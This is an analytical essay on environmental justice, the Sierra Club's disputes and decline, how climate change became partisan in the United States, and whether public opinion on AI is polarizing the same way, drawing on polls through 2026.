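Incomes and home values were also lower near the facilities, but race was more closely associated with their location, even after the researchers controlled for region and urbanization. The researchers also counted people living near closed or abandoned waste sites. Three out of five Black and Hispanic Americans had such a site in their community, but so did more than half of all Americans, which makes this result weaker than it sounds.

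The commission concluded that race had been a factor in where the facilities went. A comparison at a single moment can't settle this, since minority families may have moved in after a facility had lowered local rents. In 1994 researchers at the University of Massachusetts, with funding from the waste industry, compared census tracts instead of ZIP codes and found no such racial gap. Paul Mohai and Robin Saha later pointed out that a facility often sits near the edge of its tract, so many of its closest neighbors live in other tracts. For the church's follow-up study in 2007, they measured actual distances and found that people of color made up 56 percent of the population within three kilometers of a facility and 30 percent elsewhere. *Wasted People*, by the sociologist Robert Bullard (2007), reports disparities in nine of the ten Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regions. In 2015 Mohai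 and Saha traced the facilities back over time and found that they had tended to go where many minority residents already lived. The commission's conclusion has therefore held up well, and the evidence for it is stronger than it was in 1987.

### Two letters to the Group of Ten

The commission had described the environmental movement as historically "white middle and upper-class in its orientation". In early 1990 activists made this complaint in letters to ten large national organizations, often called the Group of Ten, that lobbied Congress and sued to enforce environmental laws. One letter, from a New Orleans group called the Gulf Coast Tenant Leadership Development Project and its allies, condemned the "whiteness" of the mainstream movement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists*.

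The better-known letter, dated March 16, came from the SouthWest Organizing Project (1990) in Albuquerque. According to High Country News, the group had spent ten years registering voters and organizing in polluted neighborhoods. About 100 people signed, including clergy, professors, union organizers, the governor of Isleta Pueblo and officers of civil rights groups. The letter's recipients included the Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society, the Wilderness Society and the Natural Resources Defense Council.

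Several of the charges concerned land. The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had backed a national monument in New Mexico that included 13,000 acres the people of Acoma Pueblo considered ancestral. The Audubon Society and the Nature Conservancy, which was not among the ten recipients, had opposed letting a Chicano development project in one of the poorest parts of the country graze sheep on wildlife areas. The signers also objected that the groups took money from polluters such as Exxon and Dow Chemical. They said the groups had hardly any people of color in senior positions, and blamed this on "racist and exclusionary practices".

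The signers called on the groups to stop operating in communities of color within 60 days, and not to resume until leaders from those communities made up 35 to 40 percent of their staff at every level. They also asked the groups to stop raising money there until they had met with representatives the signers chose, and to list their nonwhite employees with salaries and job types. No national organization could have replaced a third of its staff in two months. Since the signers also asked for "frank and open dialogue", the deadline was probably a starting point for negotiation.

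Hiring would not have settled the dispute over the sheep, because conservationists wanted the wildlife areas free of livestock and the herders needed the grass. The important question was who would decide. High Country News' *Letter of intent* argues that outsiders misread the letter as a request to join the big groups' agenda, when the signers were inviting environmentalists into a wider struggle for economic and social justice. This fairly describes the letter's spirit, but the letter's most specific demand was still about jobs.

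### Seventeen principles and an executive order

Activists from the region met in Albuquerque that April, according to the Southwest Network for Environmental & Economic Justice. In October 1991 the Commission for Racial Justice brought several hundred people to Washington for the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit. Michael Fischer of the Sierra Club and John Adams of the Natural Resources Defense Council spoke, and Dana Alston replied for the delegates. She said they saw the environment as where people live, work and play, and wanted a relationship of equals with the large groups.

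The delegates adopted 17 Principles of Environmental Justice. Some dealt with pollution, including demands to stop producing toxic and radioactive waste and to compensate its victims in full. In the seventh, the delegates claimed a right to take part as equal partners at every level of decision-making, from assessing needs to enforcement. In others, they affirmed the sacredness of "Mother Earth", recognized the treaty rights of Native Americans, and opposed military occupation and the destructive operations of multinational corporations. They had far more demands than the freeze campaign, but they had written them together. The list was long because the delegates were a coalition of Black Southerners living beside landfills, farmworkers exposed to pesticides and Native Americans living near uranium mines.

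The government responded most clearly to the 1987 report's narrower requests, which were for an executive order, an EPA office and an advisory council. The EPA opened the office in 1992 and set up the council in 1993. In February 1994 President Bill Clinton signed the executive order, which required federal agencies to identify and address the disproportionate harm their policies did to minority and low-income communities.

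The order gave nobody a right to sue, and in 2004 the EPA's inspector general found that the agency had not consistently carried it out. President Joe Biden later did much more, including promising to direct 40 percent of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. President Trump revoked Clinton's order in January 2025, and that March the EPA announced that it was closing its environmental justice offices. The movement had gained its place in government through presidential orders, so another president could remove it without asking Congress.

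### Who works for environmental groups

Twenty-four years after the letters, the environmental sociologist Dorceta Taylor produced the fullest count of staff and leaders at large and small groups, surveying 191 conservation and preservation groups for *The State of Diversity in Environmental Organizations* (2014). Members of ethnic minorities made up about 38 percent of the US population at the time but 12.0 percent of the groups' paid staff, 12.8 percent of recent hires and 4.6 percent of board members. Of the 114 groups that reported their president's race, 113 had a white president. White women had made large gains, and women held just over half of the leadership positions. Diversity manager was the one job that minorities were more likely than whites to hold, and only 12 groups had a diversity manager.

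Taylor attributed some of this to recruitment through word of mouth and personal networks, which tend to reproduce the existing workforce. Interns were 22.5 percent minority, nearly twice the share among new hires, so a lack of interested young people can't be the whole explanation. But her response rate was only 20 percent. She also dropped 155 responses that were too incomplete, and noted that some people quit when the questions turned to the diversity of their leaders. If those people worked for the least diverse groups, the true figures were lower.

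Green 2.0, the campaign that commissioned Taylor's study, has since published annual counts. Trellis' *Environmental NGOs inch forward racial and ethnic diversity* puts the share of staff of color at 26.3 percent in 2020. By 2022, according to Nexus Media, people of color made up 36.5 percent of full-time staff and 34 percent of senior staff, and led 31 percent of the groups. A year later, E&E News' *Green groups' diversity push stalls in key areas* reported that 56.2 percent of board members were white, compared with 95.4 percent in Taylor's survey.

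These figures overstate the progress, because Green 2.0 collects data from several dozen mostly large organizations, and Taylor had found that small ones were less diverse. But differences in the sample probably don't explain all of such a large change, especially on boards. The progress may also not last. Green 2.0 (2024) announced the first decline since its counts began, with full-time staff of color down by "9%", which might mean percent or percentage points. Its *2024 Transparency Report* (2024) also found declines among board members, senior staff and heads of organizations, in some cases to around their 2020 levels.

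### The Sierra Club's arguments over immigration and John Muir

The Sierra Club has faced the opposite complaint, that its widening agenda is mission drift. In the first big fight, over immigration, the people who wanted the club to take up another issue were restrictionists. The club had long worried about population growth, and some members argued that it couldn't protect American land while immigration kept adding people. In 1996 its board declared the club neutral on immigration levels. Dissenting members forced a referendum, and in April 1998 about 60 percent of voters chose to stay neutral, while about 40 percent wanted the club to call for lower immigration.

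The restrictionists then tried to win control of the board. Their candidates in 2004 included Richard Lamm, a former Democratic governor of Colorado. Outside anti-immigration groups urged their supporters to join the club and vote, and the club's established leaders warned of a hostile takeover. Members turned out in record numbers and defeated Lamm and his allies by huge margins.

A major donor's threat complicated this victory. The investor David Gelbaum, who gave the club more than $100 million, told the Los Angeles Times in 2004 that he had warned its director in the 1990s that he would never give it another dollar if it came out against immigration. This doesn't prove that he bought the board's neutrality, and the members cast their own votes. But restrictionists could reasonably complain that a donor had a say in the policy before the members voted on it.

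The next dispute came in July 2020, two months after the police killing of George Floyd. Michael Brune, the executive director, wrote that the club's founder, John Muir, had made derogatory comments about Black and Indigenous people that drew on racist stereotypes. He added that some other early leaders had promoted eugenics, and he promised to move $5 million into racial justice work and hire more diverse staff. In 2021, three board members objected that Brune had misrepresented Muir, whose view of Native Americans grew much more respectful with age. One of the three, Aaron Mair, had been the board's first Black president, so the dispute did not simply divide white traditionalists from newcomers of color.

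The losses became widely known in November 2025 through a New York Times investigation, the opening of which is reproduced in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*. The Times found that the club had lost 60 percent of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019. Since 2022 it had laid off employees three times while trying to close a projected $40 million deficit, and it had less to give to political campaigns. In a June 2025 letter, a group of its managers described a "downward spiral". Legal Planet's *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?* (2025), a post on an environmental law blog sympathetic to the cause, accepted the Times's conclusion that the club had caused its own decline by embracing racial justice, labor rights, gay rights and immigrant rights.

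The club rejects this account. Loren Blackford became executive director in September 2025 after two decades on the board. She told McDonnell (2026), in *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump — and fix itself*, that she "adamantly disagrees" that the group lost focus, and that membership was rising again. She also argued that caring about equity helps the club do its work, and pointed to its local chapters, which let it show in almost any court that a policy harms its members. Those chapters are valuable, but the club had them long before 2020, so they support having a large membership more than having a wide agenda.

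Some of the new work fits the club's existing mission. The club has fought air and water pollution since 1970, so it already has reason to care who breathes the worst air, and the 1987 study gave it evidence about where to look. A position on Middle East politics is much harder to derive from that mission, yet McDonnell reports that the club got pulled into debates about that and about police brutality.

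### What caused the club's losses

The critics' causal claim is harder to judge, because the agenda grew at the same time as several other things went wrong. Donors had given generously to green groups during Trump's first term, and some of the club's four million names were bound to disappear once he left office. A retrospective that the Sierra Club published for its 125th anniversary in 2017, defending its habit of adapting to new constituencies, gives the total at that time as 2.7 million. A 60 percent loss from four million leaves 1.6 million. The share of the loss that merely undid the growth since 2017 is therefore

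(4.0 − 2.7) ÷ (4.0 − 1.6) ≈ 54 percent

So the end of the surge could explain about half of the decline, and perhaps more, because people began joining right after the November 2016 election. It can't easily explain why the total fell more than a million below its 2017 level. "Supporters" is also a looser category than dues-paying members, and changes in how the club counted or contacted them could have raised or lowered the number.

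McDonnell found many environmental groups short of money in 2025, even though Trump's return should have produced a second surge. Small donations had dried up, the government had cut grants, and large donors such as Bill Gates had changed their priorities. These problems can explain some of the club's difficulties in 2025, but not the $40 million deficit it already had in 2023.

Management better explains the deficit. The club had expanded while donations were high, and it needed them to stay high to pay for the staff and programs it had added. Its leadership was also unstable. Brune resigned in 2021, after the club was criticized for how it handled complaints of sexual misconduct. His permanent successor, Ben Jealous, was the club's first Black executive director. *A former Sierra Club Foundation director sues over internal racism*, an Associated Press story published in The Independent,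 reports that he cut about 10 percent of the staff. The employees' union fought the layoffs. In August 2025 the board fired Jealous after employees accused him of harassment and bullying. He denies the accusations and calls his removal "racial retaliation".

The evidence that the wider agenda hurt the Sierra Club is mostly testimony from insiders, some of whom told the Times that it alienated members and muddied the message. Insiders could see arguments over language and priorities take up the staff's time, but they were less able to tell why more than two million people stopped giving or answering emails, which would take a survey of those people. Other large environmental groups, such as the Natural Resources Defense Council, also committed themselves to racial equity around 2020 and have reported no comparable collapse, so such commitments can't be enough to cause one. But the Sierra Club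 went further than most into subjects outside the environment, and this probably worsened its internal conflicts and lost it some members. The effect on its finances is harder to separate from the effect of how it spent the surge of money, since some of that money paid for the new work.

### People, issues and the power to decide

When critics and defenders argue about inclusion, they often conflate three changes that an organization can make separately. It can hire or recruit new people, take up the issues those people care about, or give them the power to decide what it does.

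Adding people without giving them much authority has a poor record. Professionals Taylor interviewed said the dominant culture of environmental groups alienated ethnic minorities, and an employee of one group told her that minority recruits in its back office often left for better-paid jobs. The National Parks Conservation Association reported gains at its Washington office in 2004 and 2005 but not in its regional offices, according to High Country News. Pedro da Silva, who directed a green finance program at the Sierra Club Foundation, alleges in a lawsuit that the foundation used a harassment complaint to force him out after he objected to racial discrimination. The foundation says his claims are without merit. Unlike the Times's sources, who thought the institution had changed too much, he complains that it changed too little.

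On the evidence, internal conflict is most closely linked to adding issues, particularly when headquarters adds them. The immigration fight was bitter too, but the members voted, and the losers had to accept that most of the club disagreed with them. The club's leaders held no vote on the wider agenda after 2020, so opponents could keep believing that a few people at headquarters had imposed it.

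Sharing the power to decide has the best record, although this judgment rests on a few cases. In the 1990s a company planned to build a uranium enrichment plant between two small Black communities in Louisiana, and residents fought it together with white neighbors. Lawyers from the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, one of the ten groups that had received the Albuquerque letter, represented them. As the clients, the local people set the goal, and the national group supplied skills they lacked. In 1997 a federal licensing board ruled against the plant, citing Clinton's order, and the company gave up the next year.

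California's 2006 climate law took a weaker approach, creating an environmental justice committee that could only advise the state's air regulators. The committee opposed a market in pollution permits, fearing that factories in poor neighborhoods would buy permits instead of cleaning up. The regulators approved the market anyway, with support from some large environmental groups, and several environmental justice organizations sued. The Natural Resources Defense Council later helped sponsor a 2012 law that reserved a quarter of the permit revenue for projects that benefit disadvantaged communities. Relations improved afterward, although those communities still had no vote on the market.

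Environmental justice groups that do control their own agenda face a different problem, their small size. In Social Policy's *When the Bear Eats You*, a founder of the Anthropocene Alliance describes a coalition of more than 430 communities, most of them working-class, nonwhite or Indigenous. It has 22 staff and a budget of about $3 million. It has won grants and a few government buyouts of flooded or contaminated homes, but he writes that most of its members still suffer decades-old hardships. He thinks such groups need better messaging, more cooperation and "a bigger and more diverse popular base".

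## How climate change became partisan, and whether AI is following

In 1970 President Nixon, a Republican, and Senator Muskie, a Democrat, competed for voters who were worried about pollution. By the 2020s few subjects divided Republicans from Democrats more than the environment, and presidents of each party routinely undid the other's climate policies. Voters in both parties still worry about AI, as they once did about the environment, but their views have begun to diverge.

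### From agreement in 1990 to a gap of fifty points

The longest record comes from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans whether the country spends too little on protecting the environment. The sociologists Aaron McCright, Chenyang Xiao and Riley Dunlap divided the answers by party from 1974 to 2012. Jeffrey Heninger summarizes their results in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts that draws on his report there about why the split happened.

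In the late 1970s Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to answer "too little". Support for more spending rose in both parties during the 1980s, but it rose faster among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the decade. In 1990 more than 70 percent of each party wanted more spending. Over the next twenty years support stayed roughly the same among Democrats and fell steeply among Republicans.

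Gallup's questions about global warming go back only to 1997, when the parties were 15 points apart. By 2021 the gap was more than 50 points. In 2023 the Pew Research Center asked people which of 21 policies should be a top priority for the president and Congress. Protecting the environment and dealing with climate change had the widest party gaps, at 47 and 46 points, about ten points wider than any other.

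American parties' growing divide on many subjects can't fully explain why the environment became partisan, because it went from one of the least divisive issues to one of the most. The Republican Party's belief in small government can't explain the change either. As AI Impacts points out, Republicans already held that belief in the 1980s, when the gap between the parties on the environment was closing.

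Heninger also compares countries, using a 2021 Pew survey of 17 rich economies. Seven had no significant political divide over climate change, and the American divide was almost twice as wide as any other. South Koreans and the French quarrel about politics as much as Americans do, but hardly at all about climate change. However, Pew asked people whether they were willing to change how they live and work, which is different from asking whether they would accept a particular tax or regulation. The survey shows that concern about the climate doesn't have to follow ideology, but not that an American carbon tax could have avoided a partisan fight.

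### How a party cue works

A party cue is a signal from politicians or partisan media that shows voters where their party stands on an issue. A Republican in 1990 might have liked clean air and had no opinion about carbon dioxide. She wasn't going to study atmospheric physics, so she needed another way to form a view.

Suppose a well-known Democrat makes climate change his personal cause and proposes a law. Republican leaders oppose it, and journalists cover the dispute as a contest between the parties. A Republican voter who follows the coverage may learn nothing about the climate, but she does learn which side people like her are on. She can follow her own party's leaders or react against the Democrats. Once many voters have done one or the other, a Republican politician who disagrees with them risks losing a primary. Dissenters lose, retire or go quiet, so later voters hear more uniform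 opposition from Republican politicians.

Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, shows how the last step works. He had accepted the evidence on climate change and proposed a carbon tax, and in 2010 he lost his primary by a huge margin. Other votes of his had also angered conservatives, but his colleagues could still see his defeat as a warning against taking his position on climate change.

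It matters for strategy whether Republican voters were following their own leaders or reacting against Democrats. In the first case, environmentalists needed more Republican allies. In the second, a famous Democratic advocate did harm even when Republican leaders were silent.

Two polls in swing states in 2011 give indirect evidence for cues. Republicans and Democrats who had less education, or who said they knew little about climate change, held similar views. Among people who knew more, Democrats were more concerned and Republicans less. Cues would produce this pattern, because people who follow the news hear the most of them. But well-informed Republicans may also understand better that cutting emissions will require taxes and regulations they dislike. Members of Congress divided by party over abortion about a decade before their voters did, which also points toward cues.

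### Al Gore, the fossil fuel companies and the news

In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger blames much of the partisanship on environmentalists' alliance with one party. He argues that they worked with Al Gore as he rose from representative to senator to vice president, but failed to cultivate rising Republicans at the same time. He also points to two defeats. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the BTU tax on the energy content of fuels, which Heninger considers badly designed because it taxed energy instead of greenhouse gases and exempted favored industries. The House passed it, but the Senate dropped it. Newt Gingrich's Republicans campaigned against it and won the House the next year.

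The second defeat was the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a treaty that required rich countries to limit their emissions. Five months before diplomats finished it, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries, such as China. The Clinton administration signed the treaty anyway but never submitted it to the Senate.

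The timing fits the tax better than it fits Gore. He had opposed President Reagan's cuts to climate research in the 1980s, when the gap between the parties was shrinking. Few voters notice a dispute over a research budget, but a president's plan to tax fuel affects everyone. The Senate vote also doesn't fit a simple partisan explanation, since no Democrat voted against the resolution. The senators agreed on the substance, but the public then saw a Democratic president and vice president promote the treaty and Republicans attack it.

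Another explanation is that industry manufactured the doubt. Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks spent years disputing the science, and Heninger thinks their choices deserve more blame than the environmentalists'. In 1998, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as getting average citizens to recognize uncertainties in climate science.

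Doubt alone should have lowered concern in both parties, however, and Democrats' support hardly changed. The tobacco companies also spent decades paying to spread doubt about whether smoking causes cancer, but the public did not divide by party over it. Industry's arguments seem to have persuaded people who already had a political reason to trust whoever repeated them. By Heninger's count, only one conservative think tank was regularly promoting climate skepticism as late as 1995, two years after the fight over the tax. So industry more likely deepened the divide than began it. Energy companies had also lobbied against the tax, though, so nobody can cleanly separate industry's influence from that of the tax fight.

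Most people learned about climate change from the news, which reported politicians' positions along with the science. Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) inspired a new generation of activists but didn't change public opinion overall. Heninger suggests that Gore could have made it less divisive by working with a Republican such as John McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger.

This would probably have helped a little. Republicans did hear from messengers in their own party soon afterward. McCain, their presidential nominee in 2008, proposed a limit on emissions with tradable permits. The same year, Gingrich filmed an advertisement with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, calling for action on climate change. The partisan gap kept widening, and Gingrich disowned the advertisement when he ran for president. A messenger from one's own party can't do much when most of its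 other leaders say the opposite.

### Could environmentalists have prevented it?

Heninger concludes that the split "was not inevitable" and came from the choices of individual people. He advises other movements to build relationships with staff and think tanks in both parties, to keep trying after a split begins, and to avoid proposing flawed bills that are likely to lose. He recommends working on local issues, because national parties often have no position on them for voters to copy. He also warns against taking up an ally's unrelated causes, because more people agree with a group about the environment than about the environment, abortion and the Middle East together.

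A critic who wrote a mock academic conference review of the report would have rejected it. The critic accepts that opinion polarized and finds it somewhat compelling that Gore and Clinton were partly to blame, but objects that the report contains little about what environmental organizations did in the early 1990s. The critic argues that the evidence doesn't show that the movement chose one side, unless Gore and Clinton count as the movement. The critic also objects that the report doesn't work out what would have happened otherwise, and argues that environmentalists could not simply have produced a Republican Al Gore.

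The critic's explanation is a conflict of interests that diplomacy could not have settled. On this view, the parties split in the 1990s because politicians then first proposed measures that would seriously reduce fossil fuel companies' profits. Earlier environmental laws had been expensive too. In 1990 large majorities of both parties in Congress passed amendments to the Clean Air Act that made coal-burning power companies pay to reduce acid rain, and President George H. W. Bush signed them. But those companies could comply by installing equipment or buying cleaner coal. Cutting carbon dioxide meant burning less fossil fuel, so the fossil fuel industry had far more reason to fight.

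The dates also fit poorly with Heninger's warning about unrelated causes. In 1990, when the parties still agreed, activists from polluted communities were criticizing the large environmental groups for caring too little about social justice. The Sierra Club's widest expansion into other issues came decades later. Taking on liberal causes may have made it harder to win Republicans back, but it can't have driven them away.

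The foreign comparisons and the 1980s data are good evidence that nothing about climate change itself required a partisan split. They are weak evidence that activists could have stopped one, so the critic is right that the report doesn't prove this. Activists' choices were one influence among several, and probably mattered less than those of the White House, the Republican leadership and the energy companies.

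The harm from the split is somewhat clearer. According to AI Impacts, the split didn't make environmentalism more popular, and it made laws harder to pass and executive policy less stable. An alliance with one party can still produce results. In August 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, with no Republican votes. But Republicans ended or shortened many of its tax credits in July 2025, also with no votes from the other party.

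### The parties trade places on AI

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. These are the percentages who said it did, with independents counted under the party they lean toward.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Republicans minus Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
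| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | +13 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | −1 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | −7 |

Concern about AI jumped in both parties in 2023, as ChatGPT and similar chatbots became widely known. Since then the national figure has not changed, but concern has fallen by 10 points among Republicans and risen by 10 among Democrats. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 percent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly moved.

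Opinion about jobs shifted in a similar way. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026 the figures were 68 and 75 percent.

Party cues seem to have caused this shift. New information about AI would probably push both parties in the same direction, as it did in 2023, and strong liberals and conservatives pay the most attention to politics, so they are the most likely to pick up party cues. President Trump's return to office in January 2025, as an enthusiast for AI with close allies in the industry, is a more likely cause than his administration's attacks on effective altruism. Pew's latest survey was in June 2026, before the main attacks in September, so they can't have caused the shift. People also tend to feel better about the country's direction when their own party holds the White House, so part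 of the change might reverse under a Democratic president, though Republicans' views of the environment did not recover in that way.

### How wide the gaps are

Surveys that ask more directly about danger also find a divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that fear of AI wiping out the human race has grown among liberals. In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

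A late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found that 64 percent think AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both parties (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 3,526 registered voters found that majorities of both parties favor stricter regulation (Reuters, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). A third poll, by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, asked about particular risks, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results by party.

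| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | The Pulse of NH |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | 19 | Reuters |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
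| High risk that people can't decide without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 | The Pulse of NH |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | 75% | 68% | 7 | Pew Research Center |

Most of these gaps are roughly as wide as the one Gallup found on global warming in 1997, and far narrower than the one it found in 2021. The comparison is loose, since the questions differ and some of the polls covered only registered voters. But it suggests that the parties no longer agree on AI the way they agreed on the environment in 1990.

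Across the rows, Republicans and Democrats are close on jobs but 30 points apart on inequality, a word that Democratic politicians have used for decades. The environment also divides the parties. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported in mid-September that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the previous year. Yet Labow found sharp party differences over whether the government should make reducing environmental harm a priority. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to put a high priority on keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. So framing affects the size of the party gap, and arguments that borrow from an existing party dispute tend to divide people along the same lines.

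### Agreement on the danger and disagreement about China

People can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about slowing it down. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and possibly falling behind. Many respondents, particularly Trump's voters, wanted to keep the lead over China and other countries.

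This seems to contradict a Fox News poll from December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach and only 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The choices each poll offered probably explain most of the difference. A voter can want care without believing that the country will lose its lead as a result, whereas Politico's question asked people to accept that it might. Similarly, most of the public favored the nuclear freeze only as long as it didn't leave the Soviets ahead, and the Senate objected to a climate treaty that set no limits for China.

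Competition with China matters less to the public than to the president. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* adds that Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to competing with China and to economic growth. These results suggest the parties disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than about what the country should give up to make it safer. Republicans would presumably resist a slowdown less if it also bound China than if it bound only the United States, but these polls didn't test that.

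### Neither party has won the voters' trust

Voters do not yet think of AI as one party's issue. In a New York Times/Siena poll from September, 42 percent trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more, which is within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. An April poll reported by Fox News (2026) had put Democrats ahead by 51 to 46 percent, also within the margin of error.

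Both polls found a good deal of indifference or distrust toward the parties. When AP-NORC let people reject both parties, 39 percent did, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. The Los Angeles Times reports that even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought it would handle AI better than the other party.

Distrust of both parties might protect AI from polarization, because voters give less weight to cues from politicians they don't believe. It might also mean that most people haven't needed an opinion on AI yet. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early June, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (The Argument, 2026). Like Republican voters in 1990, people who fear AI without thinking about it much have a general worry but no settled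 view of what the government should do, so a clear signal from their party could still move them.

### Data centers and the 2026 elections

The 2026 congressional campaign gave voters some clear signals, mostly about the data centers that run AI. Trump promoted building them, and many Democrats campaigned against them. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed having one in their community. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the researchers who conducted the survey, argues that the issue contributed to the Democrats' victory in November. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers or related construction, including some in conservative states such as Kansas and North Dakota.

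Exit polls show that opposition to data centers crossed party lines. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, and most Republicans didn't want one nearby. But those Republicans still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

The claim that data centers helped Democrats win is plausible but unproven. In the August survey, opponents of data centers were more likely to favor Democratic candidates even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But some people who already planned to vote for a Democrat may have turned against data centers after hearing the candidate attack them, in which case they were following a party cue. Republicans also had larger problems. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes an electorate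 exhausted and exasperated by the president.

Opposing a data center is also different from fearing advanced AI. When opponents explained their reasons in their own words in the August survey, 28 percent mentioned environmental harm, 15 percent noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Heninger's advice about local issues works here in the sense that Republicans and Democrats have joined the same fights. But keeping a data center out of a town doesn't make a company train its models more safely, and the company can build somewhere else.

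### Which parts of the climate pattern are present

AI already shares several conditions with climate change in the mid-1990s. The subject is technical, and a rich industry has much to lose from strict rules. Opponents can object that China would gain from American restraint. The president has also given Republicans a clear cue by calling warnings about AI a hoax, a word he has long used about climate change.

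AI has no equivalent of Al Gore, however. Rothschild describes Democrats as talking about the urgency of AI without a common plan. The AI industry is also less united than the fossil fuel companies were, since the heads of some leading AI companies have asked for a slower pace. Those spending against regulation have avoided choosing a party. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by AI investors and executives, set up one affiliate for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

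Republican leaders also disagree in public, with populists such as Steve Bannon calling for federal action on AI. It isn't clear how many voters follow the populists. In Fox News's April poll, 57 percent of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement viewed AI favorably, compared with 53 percent of Republicans overall. The difference is small, and a person can like AI and still want rules for it, but the poll gives no sign that Bannon has turned Trump's most loyal supporters against the technology. By Election Day, many Republican candidates had distanced themselves from unrestricted data center construction because voters in their districts objected, which is better evidence that the president's influence has limits.

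Opinion about AI is following the climate pattern in part. Voters have quickly begun to differ by party in how worried they are, but most Republicans still want stricter regulation. Republican support for environmental spending was just as solid before 1993, when a Democratic president proposed a specific tax. Something similar could happen with AI soon, because the Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and have an electoral incentive to regulate it. If they write a bill alone and Trump campaigns against it, Republican voters will learn where their party stands. A bill with Republican sponsors would make the party's position less clear.

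## Radical flanks and the effects of disowning founders

In September 2026 the White House attacked AI safety mainly by attacking the people who had started it, and some people in the field have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. Hardly anyone has tested whether such a disavowal, in which a person or organization publicly breaks with founders, members or allies, reduces stigma by association. The closest evidence comes from research on how a movement's radicals affect its moderates, and from two American organizations that expelled communists early in the Cold War.

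### How radicals affect moderates

In 1975 the political scientist Jo Freeman described the more revolutionary women's groups as a "radical flank" that made other feminists look respectable. The sociologist Herbert Haines later used the term "radical flank effect" for any increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderates caused by its radicals.

Radicals can help a movement's moderates when people compare the two groups. Someone who has just watched protesters smash windows may find a petition more reasonable, and officials who fear the protesters may give the petitioners part of what they want. But radicals hurt the moderates when people lump the two groups together and blame the petitioners for the broken windows.

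In a 1984 article, Haines looked for the effect in the money that seven civil rights organizations received from outside donors, such as foundations, churches, companies and the government, between 1957 and 1970. Outside income rose for moderate groups such as the National Urban League, especially in the late 1960s, while two of the most radical groups, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality, received less after 1965. Many people believed that Black militancy and the urban riots had caused a white backlash against the whole movement, but such a backlash should have reduced the moderates' income too. Haines concluded that white donors were funding the moderates as an alternative to the radicals.

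Haines's data have large gaps. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan 1990) reports that 46 percent of the outside income in Haines's later book on the subject was estimated or missing. Haines also left out the finances of the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, although his argument relied on white fear of them. Donors had other reasons to give, too. Television had shown police attacking peaceful marchers, and new federal antipoverty programs were paying groups like the Urban League to run job training. Haines's figures are strong evidence against a backlash among donors, but they don't show how much of the new money the radicals brought in.

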